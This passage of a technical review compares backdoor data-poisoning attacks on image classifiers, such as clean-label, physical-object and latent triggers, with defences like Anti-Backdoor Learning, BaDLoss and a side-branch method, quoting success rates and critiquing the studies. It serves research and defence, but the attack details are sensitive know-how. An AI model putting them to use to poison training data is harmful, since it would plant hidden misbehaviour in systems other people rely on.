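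The low-confidence condition is almost the reverse of the principle behind *Narcissus*. It requires a trigger that makes a bird look less like a bird to a clean network, which builds Turner and colleagues' idea of weakening the class features into the trigger. COMBAT shows that the condition isn't necessary. Its penalty favors triggers that leave a clean network's predictions unchanged, including "bird" for pictures of birds, yet the attack succeeds with enough poisoned pictures. In Yang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the attack derived from the bound reached 10.18% with 20 pictures, and 93.1% with 500 pictures and its published settings.

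### Triggers that change with each picture

The independence condition is hard to meet if the trigger depends on the picture. In *Towards Sample-Specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) give two reasons why such triggers fail when the labels are correct.

A clean-label trigger that changes from picture to picture is hard to learn for two reasons. First, it competes with class features that already explain the label. Second, the variation itself makes learning harder. When every poisoned picture carries the same pattern, each one strengthens the same weights. When the patterns differ, learning to detect one may do little to help detect the next, and the network has to find what they have in common. Because each correctly labeled picture contributes only a little to learning the trigger, spreading these contributions over many weights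 makes the trigger even harder to learn.

SSBA, the sample-specific trigger that Abad and colleagues tested, offers some evidence for the second reason. It was hard to learn when only a small fraction of the training data was poisoned, even with wrong labels, though this may be partly because the trigger is faint.

Zhu and colleagues' attack, BAAT, uses natural attributes as triggers. If the attribute is purple hair, the altered pixels differ from one portrait to the next, but the network can treat purple hair as a single feature. An editing model can also make a large change that doesn't look like noise.

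Yang and colleagues tested BAAT on four datasets. With 20 poisoned images per dataset, its attack success rate (ASR) was 34.99% on CIFAR-10 and 37.01% on the face dataset CelebA-8. The ASR was 83.30% on CIFAR-100 with 50 poisoned images and 93.40% on IN-100 with 520. The checkerboard trigger reached 83.76% on IN-100. However, BAAT was the only attack in the comparison without a limit on pixel changes, and it altered the IN-100 images much more than the checkerboard did. Its success on IN-100 could therefore come from the size of its edits rather than their naturalness.

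Natural images already vary in attributes such as hair colour. This variation reduces the whitened size of a trigger that changes such an attribute, so the trigger may have to be large to work at all.

COMBAT is a partial counterexample to the claim that changing patterns fail, because its generator takes each picture as input and can produce a different trigger for it. However, Huynh and colleagues describe an "input-aware" trigger as a separate variant, which suggests that COMBAT's standard triggers don't differ much between pictures.

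### Physical objects

A physical trigger, such as a pair of sunglasses, also looks different in every photograph, because the angle, lighting and size change. In *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*, Dao, Doan and Wong studied such triggers in face recognition and animal classification. They wanted the network to mistake one particular person or animal for another when the object was present, such as labelling a cat with a tennis ball "koala". They measured ASR only on pictures of that person or animal, so it isn't directly comparable with the ASR of attacks that work on every class.

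Adding pictures of the target person wearing the sunglasses, the obvious clean-label attack, had almost no effect. The network could already recognise the person, and in effect learned that this person sometimes wears sunglasses, not that sunglasses identify the person.

Dao and colleagues instead leave the object out of the poisoned pictures. They make faint changes to ordinary pictures of the target class, calculated so that training on them affects the network much as training on mislabelled pictures of the object would. The table compares the approaches when training can change all the weights of a pretrained network. Each attack poisoned 26 to 30 pictures. The last row gives results for whichever of three methods for calculating the changes was most effective overall.

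| Poisoned pictures | Sunglasses | Fake beard | Tennis ball | Phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target class with the object, correct labels | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Digital image of the object pasted in, wrong labels | 17.3% | 59.5% | 26.6% | 1.2% |
| Photographs with the real object, wrong labels | 99.5% | 100.0% | 73.0% | 56.4% |
| Target class with faint changes, correct labels | 99.1% | 100.0% | 75.3% | 61.5% |

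(For the two animal triggers, the first row also uses a pasted image of the object.)

Wrong labels were not enough when the object was a pasted digital image. Dao and colleagues think the network memorised the exact appearance of the image and didn't recognise the real object. Photographs of the real object worked much better, and so did the faint changes, which they believe teach the network general features of the object.

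When magnified, the changes contain shapes that resemble sunglasses or tennis balls, but the network doesn't seem to have simply learned the object a person would see. In another test with the tennis ball, changes calculated on a ResNet-18 gave an ASR of 81.5% on a ResNet-18 but no more than 0.4% on any of three other kinds of network. If the changes taught a network what a tennis ball looks like, they should have had some effect on the others too. The poisoned pictures seem to contain signals that only one kind of network detects, and the ball happens to activate the same internal features. Calculating the changes on all four kinds of network together raised the ASR to 87–94% on the three convolutional networks, but only to 37.2% on the transformer.

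*Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World* (Dao, Le and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of this research, describes the hidden signal as a mixture of information from the object and adversarial features, which affect the network but mean little to a person. The paper also reports that unintended objects or people could activate the backdoor, so the association was broader than the chosen object.

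In the earlier version, just adding the object worked for one of five pairs of people. For that pair, the ASR was 35.0% when pictures with sunglasses made up 5% of the target class, and 81.5% when they made up 10%. It stayed at zero for the other four. But in the successful pair, a network trained without any pictures with sunglasses already mistook one person for the other in 26.21% of such pictures. Dao and colleagues suspect that the target person's ordinary eyeglasses resembled the sunglasses. When they removed the training pictures with the strongest trigger features, the ASR fell sharply.

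The visible object also matters at test time. Sunglasses hide the eyes and nose, which a face recogniser relies on, so they weaken the class features that the trigger has to overcome, whereas a tennis ball leaves most of a cat visible. Dao and colleagues think this is a likely reason their attacks worked better on faces than on animals.

### Triggers in generated training data

Some developers enlarge small training sets with synthetic pictures. Xiang and colleagues found that clean-label triggers tend to work less well on such pictures, and designed one that changes a picture's latent representation rather than editing its pixels directly. The latent representation is the compressed description from which an image generator, here Stable Diffusion, produces the picture. They apply the same latent change every time, but the generator turns it into different pixel changes in each picture. As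 with BAAT, the assumption is that the network can learn a consistent feature without seeing identical pixel changes.

They tested this on six small datasets, three of which had only 100 original pictures per class. They generated four new pictures from each original and poisoned 20% of the target class. The table gives the average ASR over all six datasets.

| Trigger | Original pictures only | With generated pictures |
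|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | 2.43% | 1.81% |
| *Narcissus* | 25.31% | 18.35% |
| COMBAT | 22.70% | 7.86% |
| Latent change | not applicable | 71.74% |

The latent trigger's ASR ranged from 39.91% on a dataset with 196 kinds of car to 98.27% on the CIFAR-10 subset.

Xiang and colleagues use the low-confidence condition from Yu and colleagues' bound to explain the difference. On a subset of ImageNet, a clean network's average confidence in the target class was 0.33 when existing triggers were added to original pictures, 0.45 when they were added to generated ones, and 0.38 with the latent trigger. They conclude that higher confidence leads to a lower attack success rate.

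Their other results don't fit this explanation well. On a dataset of pets, generated pictures raised confidence only from 0.29 to 0.30 but cut COMBAT's ASR from 18.08% to 4.40%. On the ImageNet subset, the latent trigger left the network more confident than existing triggers did on original pictures, but its ASR was 72.44%, against 40.89% for the best of them. The explanation also has a logical gap, because a looser upper limit on the loss doesn't mean the loss itself is higher.

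The small training sets may have been a bigger obstacle than the generated pictures. On the CIFAR-10 subset, none of the existing attacks exceeded a 10.77% success rate, even on original pictures. Poisoning 20% of a class of 100 gives 20 poisoned pictures, and most of the same attacks failed with that number in Yang and colleagues' tests.

It's also unclear how much of the latent trigger's success comes from poisoning. Xiang and colleagues optimise it to make a fixed stand-in classifier choose the target class, with no penalty like COMBAT's for fooling clean networks, and their main results don't include an ASR for unpoisoned networks. The confidence figures are some indirect evidence that the trigger doesn't work on its own. If it pushed every picture towards the target class, it should make a clean network very confident about pictures that really belong there, and the network was not.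 Measuring the ASR on unpoisoned networks would be an easy and more direct test.

### A stronger trigger at test time

Researchers often make the trigger stronger at test time than in training. *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) treats the two strengths as separate quantities.

A simple model shows why the extra strength can help. Training fixes a weight w for the trigger. At test time, a trigger of strength α adds about wα to the target class's score, so it succeeds on every picture where that score would otherwise trail the highest score by less than wα. Suppose wα is 3, and the gap is less than 3 for half of the test pictures and less than 4.5 for 90% of them. Making the trigger 1.5 times as strong then raises the ASR from 50% to 90% without any change to the network.

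If w is close to zero, amplifying the trigger has no effect. Amplification can therefore help distinguish a trigger that the network has learned weakly from one that it hasn't learned at all. Yang and colleagues tested most of their attacks with and without amplification.

| Trigger and dataset | ASR at training strength | ASR at 1.5 times that strength |
|---|---|---|
| SIG, CIFAR-10 | 0.36% | 0.37% |
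| COMBAT, CIFAR-10 | 6.08% | 23.17% |
| *Narcissus*, CIFAR-100 | 11.42% | 25.48% |
| COMBAT, IN-100 | 57.68% | 85.43% |
| Checkerboard, IN-100 | 83.76% | 98.14% |
| Checkerboard, CIFAR-10, unpoisoned network | 5.20% | 5.18% |

The network had apparently learned nothing about SIG's stripes. COMBAT's rise on CIFAR-10 is harder to interpret, because strengthening an optimised pattern might also make it fool an unpoisoned network more often. The last row rules this out for the checkerboard, whose effect on an unpoisoned network didn't grow with its strength.

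Yang and colleagues also raised the checkerboard's ASR on a transformer, ViT-Small, from 35.77% to 79.63% by doubling the trigger's strength at test time, with the same 20 poisoned pictures. The transformer had learned the association, but too weakly for the original trigger to work on most pictures.

A fair comparison of training strengths holds the test strength fixed. On CIFAR-10, the ASR at a test strength of 10/255 was nearly the same whether the network was trained with a checkerboard of 4/255 (95.92%) or 10/255 (95.72%). On IN-100, the ASR at a test strength of 24/255 was higher after training at 16/255 (98.14%) than at 12/255 (89.21%). Flynn and colleagues found that the ASR first rises and then falls as the training trigger gets stronger, so the IN-100 networks may have been on the rising part of that curve and the CIFAR-10 networks near its peak.

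### Nine attacks at a very small budget

Yang and colleagues compared the checkerboard with nine other clean-label attacks. They limited every attack except BAAT to the same pixel change, 16/255 on IN-100 and 10/255 on the other datasets. Attacks that needed a stand-in network had an advantage, because the stand-in was the same kind of network as the one under attack. The table shows the ASR for six of the nine, with the trigger at its training strength. The last column comes from a separate test that used 500 poisoned images and each competing attack's published settings.

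| Attack | CIFAR-10, 20 pictures | CIFAR-100, 50 pictures | CelebA-8, 20 pictures | IN-100, 520 pictures | CIFAR-10, 500 pictures, published settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | 0.57% | 0.15% | 6.11% | 0.13% | 23.12% |
| SIG | 0.36% | 0.35% | 7.17% | 0.11% | 92.5% |
| *Narcissus* | 0.53% | 11.42% | 8.29% | 10.25% | 50.1% |
| Yu and colleagues | 10.18% | 8.04% | 47.82% | 1.37% | 93.1% |
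| COMBAT | 6.08% | 4.77% | 36.45% | 57.68% | 92.18% |
| BAAT | 34.99% | 83.30% | 37.01% | 93.40% | 95.12% |
| Checkerboard | 95.72% | 96.39% | 100.00% | 83.76% | 100% |

Five of the nine rival attacks scored below 1% on CIFAR-10 with 20 pictures, which shows that they are weak with so few pictures but doesn't show that networks can't learn their triggers. With 500 pictures, four of the six rivals in the table exceeded 90%. The published settings also allowed some attacks a stronger trigger in that test, so the results don't show whether the extra pictures or the stronger triggers mattered more. Yang and colleagues used a strength of 16/255 for the checkerboard in the 500-picture test without matching it to the rivals' settings, so its lead there isn't a like-for-like result.

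Several rival attacks did much better on CelebA-8 than on CIFAR-10 with the same number of poisoned pictures, even though 20 pictures are only 0.04% of the target class in CelebA-8. Yang and colleagues suggest that the checkerboard benefits from the smooth backgrounds in aligned face photographs. That explanation is less convincing for COMBAT, whose triggers are smoother. Some of these triggers may also affect unpoisoned networks more on CelebA-8, where the classes differ only in make-up, smiling and whether the mouth is open. The comparison includes no baseline results from unpoisoned networks for these triggers.

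Scores for the same attack can also differ between research groups. SIG reached 92.5% with 500 poisoned pictures in Yang and colleagues' test, but 69.35% with 2,500 in Huynh and colleagues'. *Narcissus* did almost as well with 25 pictures in Huynh and colleagues' test (47.86%) as with 500 in Yang and colleagues' (50.1%). Trigger strength, network and training recipe can evidently matter more than a 20-fold difference in the number of poisoned pictures.

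## Are poisoned examples always learned first?

Networks learn poisoned examples first in many dirty-label attacks that use a large number of them, but often don't when the poisoned examples are few or correctly labelled. For example, a network can learn a checkerboard trigger from 20 poisoned pictures without fitting those pictures any sooner than the clean ones. This is a problem for defences that look for poisoned examples by their low loss early in training. These defences assume that networks learn poisoned examples first, which Li and colleagues proposed in 2021.

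### Nine attacks and a defence

Li and colleagues trained a small convolutional network, WideResNet-16-1, on CIFAR-10 with nine different attacks, each poisoning 10% of the training data. Under all nine, the average loss fell faster on poisoned examples than on clean ones, and under six it was almost zero on poisoned examples after two epochs. The three slower attacks were SIG, which uses stripes as its trigger, and two that target the network's internal features. The loss on poisoned examples also fell faster when more of the training data was poisoned.

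Ying and Wu (2023), in *DLP*, reported the same pattern for a small patch and for SIG, again with 10% poisoned. They tracked training accuracy instead of loss, and accuracy rose sooner on the poisoned examples.

The 10% poisoning rate for the clean-label attacks in these experiments may be a share of the target class rather than of the whole training set, but this isn't clear. Ten per cent of CIFAR-10 would be every picture in the target class, and a network trained that way might not recognise the class without the trigger, which would lower its clean accuracy. In Li and colleagues' tests, however, clean accuracy was 84.16% with SIG, a clean-label attack, and between 82% and 86% with the four dirty-label attacks.

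Their defence has two stages. For the first 20 of 100 epochs, training minimises

sign(ℓ − γ) × ℓ

for each example, where ℓ is its ordinary loss and γ is a threshold, set to 0.5. Above the threshold this is ordinary training. Below it the sign flips, and training pushes the loss back up. A loss of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of about 61% for the given label, so clean examples should hover around that level. Li and colleagues expect poisoned examples to drop well below it because their loss falls so quickly. The defence then isolates the 1% of examples with the lowest loss, which is 500 pictures in CIFAR-10.

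In the second stage, training lowers the loss on all the other examples and raises it on the isolated ones. If 5,000 pictures carry the trigger, at least 4,500 remain in the ordinary training data. The method can still work because the isolated pictures share a trigger and a label. Weakening the link between trigger and label raises the loss on all of them at once and also counteracts what the network learns from the poisoned pictures the defence missed.

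The method reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) across ten attacks on CIFAR-10 from 97.73% to 7.69%, and clean accuracy rose from 83.55% to 84.76%. It was still fairly effective when half of the training set carried the trigger, with an ASR of 4.98% for the small patch and between 16% and 27% for three other attacks. When 70% of the training set carried the trigger, the method failed against two of these four attacks.

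The threshold γ was important. With γ at 0, which amounts to ordinary training, few of the isolated pictures were poisoned, even though the attack was a simple patch on 10% of the data. By epoch 20, many clean pictures also have a low loss. Clean and poisoned pictures can overlap in this way even when their average losses differ. If only 2% of the 45,000 clean pictures have a lower loss than the poisoned ones, those 900 pictures outnumber the 500 that the defence isolates.

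### Why a shared trigger makes the gradients agree

In a linear classifier, a poisoned picture with content x and trigger δ changes the weights in proportion to (1 − p)(x + δ), where p is the probability the model gives to the label. Adding up the changes from n poisoned pictures gives

Σ (1 − pᵢ) xᵢ + δ Σ (1 − pᵢ).

The trigger's contribution always points in the same direction, so it grows in proportion to n, the number of relabelled pictures. If the contents of the pictures have nothing in common, their contributions partly cancel, and their total grows only roughly in proportion to √n. With 100 relabelled pictures, the trigger's contribution is about 100 times as large as with one picture, while that of the contents is only about 10 times as large.

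Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured this agreement in *BackdoorBench*, a large comparison of attacks and defences, using a PreActResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. For each parameter, they divided the square of the average gradient by the variance of the gradient across examples. This ratio is high when most examples push the parameter the same way. They used Blended, a dirty-label attack that fades a second picture into the whole image. The ratio was much higher for poisoned examples than for clean ones at every poison fraction and strength they tried, especially early in training.

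Part of this difference would exist even without a trigger. The poisoned pictures all have the same label, while the clean ones belong to ten classes that push the network's weights in different directions. It would be fairer to compare the poisoned pictures with clean pictures from a single class. Still, the poisoned pictures came from many classes, so they had little in common apart from the trigger and the label.

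Gradient agreement alone doesn't make learning fast. Wu and colleagues note that when only 0.1% of the training set carries the trigger, the poisoned examples' gradients agree and are individually large, but their total is too small to dominate training. They also counted forgetting events and found that the network forgot poisoned examples less often than clean ones only when the poison fraction and the strength were both high enough. Otherwise, it forgot them more often.

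### Triggers that networks fit late

In some cases in the same benchmark, networks learned the clean examples first. With Blended and SIG, the loss generally fell faster on poisoned examples than on clean ones, and the gap grew with the poison fraction and the trigger strength. But in some settings of BadNets, Gu and colleagues' original patch attack, the loss fell more slowly on poisoned examples, though the trained networks still had a high ASR. Wu and colleagues suspect that random cropping and similar changes during training disrupted the small patch. Li and colleagues left out such augmentation from their attacks because it can hinder a backdoor, so their experiments may have favoured early learning of poisoned examples.

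Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, also found that the network learned some kinds of poisoned example faster than clean ones and others more slowly. They tested seven attacks on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50, mostly with about 1% of the training set poisoned. Examples made by blending faint random noise into pictures and relabelling them were much harder to learn than clean ones at a low poison fraction, but easier at a high one.

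A dirty-label attack can easily produce this reversal. The network trains on thousands of clean truck pictures, and learning to recognise trucks raises the loss on a truck labelled "bird". If many relabelled pictures carry a strong trigger, the network links the trigger to "bird" before it learns to recognise trucks. If the trigger is faint and rare, the network learns to recognise trucks first, and the loss on the poisoned pictures stays high until the network also learns the trigger.

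The studies differ in all the conditions that matter here.

| Study and trigger | Labels | Share of training set poisoned | Largest pixel change | Loss on poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, Blended | Wrong | 10% | 51/255 | Falls faster than on clean ones |
| Alex and colleagues, blended noise | Wrong | Low | 19/255 | Falls more slowly |
| Alex and colleagues, blended noise | Wrong | Sufficiently high | 19/255 | Falls faster |
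| Yang and colleagues, checkerboard | Correct | 0.04% | 10/255 | About the same or higher |

(The pixel changes for the blended triggers are the maximum possible at blending weights of 20% and 7.5%.)

Other triggers in the training data can also affect whether a network learns a particular trigger at all. Alex and colleagues changed a single corner pixel in traffic signs from GTSRB, with 4% of the training set poisoned. This trigger had an ASR of 1.00% on its own and 93.11% when they added five other attacks to the same training set. One of those attacks put a patch in the same corner, and Alex and colleagues suggest that the network learned from it to use that part of the picture, although the two triggers had different target classes. On CIFAR-10, however, the single pixel's ASR fell from 67.12% to 34.97% when other attacks were present.

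### A low loss with or without the trigger

When the labels are correct, the loss on a poisoned picture can fall because the network has learned the class features, even if it hasn't learned the trigger. Suppose, as in the logistic example, that a picture's margin is the sum of a part from its class features and a part from the trigger. The loss depends only on the sum. The last column of the table shows how the trigger affects a new picture of a truck whose content gives "bird" a margin of −3.

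| Poisoned picture | Margin from content | Margin from trigger | Loss | Margin of new truck with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird, network has learned birds | +4 | 0 | 0.02 | −3, still a truck |
| Bird, network has learned the trigger | 0 | +4 | 0.02 | +1, "bird" |
| Relabelled truck, trigger not learned | −3 | 0 | 3.05 | −3, still a truck |
| Relabelled truck, trigger learned | −3 | +4 | 0.31 | +1, "bird" |

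The two birds have the same loss, but only one network has a backdoor. The loss is more informative for a relabelled truck, because it can fall only if the network learns the trigger or memorises the picture. To distinguish the two bird cases, an experimenter has to remove the trigger from the training picture and see whether the loss rises, as Turner and colleagues did, or track the attack success rate on other classes during training.

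This makes the checkerboard result less surprising. The 20 poisoned pictures had correct labels, so the network could fit them at roughly the same pace as other pictures of the class. When Yang and colleagues applied *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, the poisoned pictures had losses similar to or higher than those of clean ones. After the defence, the ASR was still 97.63%, and clean accuracy had fallen from 94.24% to 91.37%. On IN-100, the ASR was 84.39%, and clean accuracy had fallen from 69.94% to 67.83%.

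The small number of poisoned pictures was a problem in itself. If Yang and colleagues kept the original 1% setting, the defence isolated 500 CIFAR-10 pictures, of which at least 480 must have been clean. Training then raised the loss on clean pictures that the network should have been learning, which probably explains the lost accuracy.

Wu and colleagues tested the same defence on Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack. None of the 500 pictures it isolated carried the trigger when 5% of CIFAR-10 was poisoned, but all 500 did when 10% was poisoned. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the larger gap in loss at high poison fractions. But 10% of CIFAR-10 is the whole target class, so the network has no clean pictures of that class and can learn it only from the trigger and the perturbed content. At 5%, half of the class is still clean, and the perturbations make the other half harder to classify,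 so clean pictures should have the lowest losses.

Another of their figures supports this reading. The backdoored network correctly classified 99% of a set of clean training pictures at 5% poisoning but only 92% at 10%, which is roughly what we would expect if it could no longer recognise one class in ten without the trigger. The jump from 0 to 500 therefore has more to do with the lack of clean bird pictures than with learning speed.

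### Comparing whole loss curves

Some earlier defences assumed that poisoned examples are easier to learn than clean ones, and others that they are harder. Alex and colleagues designed one, BaDLoss, that allows for both. It requires 250 training examples that the defender knows to be clean. The network trains for 30 epochs, and the defence records the loss of every example after each epoch. It treats these losses as a list of numbers, sᵢ for example i, and calculates the average distance

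average of ‖sᵢ − g‖ over the 50 nearest known-clean curves g.

Suppose that a typical clean example has losses of 2.0, 1.2 and 0.6 in three successive epochs. An example that the network learns early, with losses of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.0, is about 2.0 away from the typical one. An example that it learns late, with losses of 2.3, 2.2 and 1.8, is about 1.6 away. Both look unusual, whereas a search for low losses would find only the first. BaDLoss removes the 40% of examples furthest from the clean curves and trains a new network on the rest.

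The table gives the average ASR on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, first with one attack at a time and then with all of them in the same training set. For comparison, it includes Alex and colleagues' version of the low-loss defence.

| Dataset and attacks | No defence | Low-loss removal | BaDLoss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one at a time | 79.20% | 81.34% | 4.02% |
| CIFAR-10, seven together | 81.12% | 63.87% | 7.98% |
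| GTSRB, one at a time | 74.41% | 45.45% | 32.70% |
| GTSRB, six together | 89.24% | 86.20% | 10.29% |

Removing low-loss examples barely helped on CIFAR-10. Alex and colleagues found the original method's unlearning stage unstable, so they instead removed the 15% of examples with the lowest loss and retrained the network. The poison fraction was also much lower than in Li and colleagues' tests. The filter may still have caught most of the poisoned pictures. If it caught 450 out of 500, the remaining 50 might be enough for the network to learn an easy trigger.

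On CIFAR-10, BaDLoss did worst against SIG's stripes, the only clean-label attack of the seven. When SIG was the only attack, its ASR was 18.90% without a defence and 19.92% with BaDLoss. We would expect this from the two birds in the margin table, since a correctly labelled picture can have an ordinary loss curve whether or not the network uses its trigger. The GTSRB results fit this explanation less well. With BaDLoss, SIG had an ASR of 60.70% on its own but 1.75% when the other attacks were present. Some dirty-label attacks also survived BaDLoss on GTSRB, including blended noise, which had an ASR of 67.26%.

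When 1% of the data is poisoned, at least 39 of every 40 examples the method removes are clean. In the tests with one attack at a time, average clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 91.89% to 85.05%. Alex and colleagues warn that the losses may be greatest for small classes, whose examples can have erratic curves simply because there are so few of them.

### A side branch for the trigger

In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (August 2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues, a different group from the designers of BAAT, propose a defence that doesn't classify individual examples. They attach a small second branch to the network during training and discard it afterwards. The branch has only two or three layers and runs straight from the picture to the final classifier. They hope that the trigger, being easier to learn than the natural content, ends up in the branch and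 disappears with it.

They first tested whether this happens without encouragement, by averaging the two branches' predictions and training on CIFAR-10 under five attacks. In the early epochs, the small branch had a higher ASR and a lower clean accuracy than the main network, as simplicity bias would predict. But this head start was not enough to keep the main network from learning the triggers too. In their complete set-up with no further measures, the main network's average ASR at the end was 90.79%.

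The full method adds four terms to the loss after the first epoch. The first makes the two branches' internal features differ, and the second makes their predictions differ. The other two use each branch's average features for every class in the previous epoch. One keeps the small branch's features close to its own averages, and the other keeps each branch's features away from the other branch's averages. With all four terms, the average ASR over the five attacks was 0.48%.

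The small branch also learns some easy clean pictures that the main network still needs to learn from, so for each picture the method gives more weight to whichever of the two is less certain. It measures uncertainty by the entropy of the predictions (how evenly they are spread over the classes). If the main network's entropy is three times that of the small branch, the main network gets 75% of the weight. Fixed weights did worse against the small patch. Equal weights gave an ASR of 0% but a clean accuracy of only 82.22%. Giving the main network 90% of the weight raised clean accuracy to 88.71% but also raised the ASR to 92.28%.

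The ablations, which removed parts of the loss, show how the method handles triggers that aren't simple. For WaNet's slight warping and for Dynamic, whose trigger changes from picture to picture, removing any one of the four terms gave an ASR between 65% and 93%, compared with just over 1% with all four. Zhu and colleagues think that the small branch needs more time to learn these triggers, and that the main network can learn them in the meantime. SIG's ASR was 0% with all four terms but between 73% and 81% when any one of three of the terms was removed, which they attribute to competition with the class features.

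The full tests covered ten attacks, four of them clean-label, mostly with 10% of the data poisoned. The CIFAR-10 averages below come from different networks and attacks, so they can't be used to rank the defences.

| Defence | Attacks | ASR without and with defence | Clean accuracy without and with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low loss, then unlearning (Li and colleagues) | Ten | 97.73%, 7.69% | 83.55%, 84.76% |
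| Whole loss curves (Alex and colleagues) | Seven, one at a time | 79.20%, 4.02% | 91.89%, 85.05% |
| Side branch (Zhu and colleagues) | Ten, one at a time | 93.21%, about 1% or less | 89.78%, 89.40% |

A defender usually doesn't know whether the data contain any poisoned examples, so a defense's effect on accuracy when the data are clean matters too. The side branch lowered accuracy on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 only from 91.19% to 90.37%. In the same comparison, *Anti-Backdoor Learning* lowered accuracy to 70.35%, because it always isolates and unlearns some examples. Li and colleagues had reported a much smaller drop for this method, from 89.12% to 88.41%. This discrepancy and the instability that Alex and colleagues encountered suggest that the unlearning stage is sensitive to its setup.

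The side branch doesn't need known-clean examples or rely on poisoned pictures having an unusual loss, so it might work against a trigger like the checkerboard. Even a small convolutional branch should be able to detect such a regular pattern. But 20 correctly labelled pictures give either branch little training signal for learning it, and Zhu and colleagues' main tests used hundreds or thousands of poisoned pictures. Their ten attacks didn't include the checkerboard, so we don't know which branch would learn it first.
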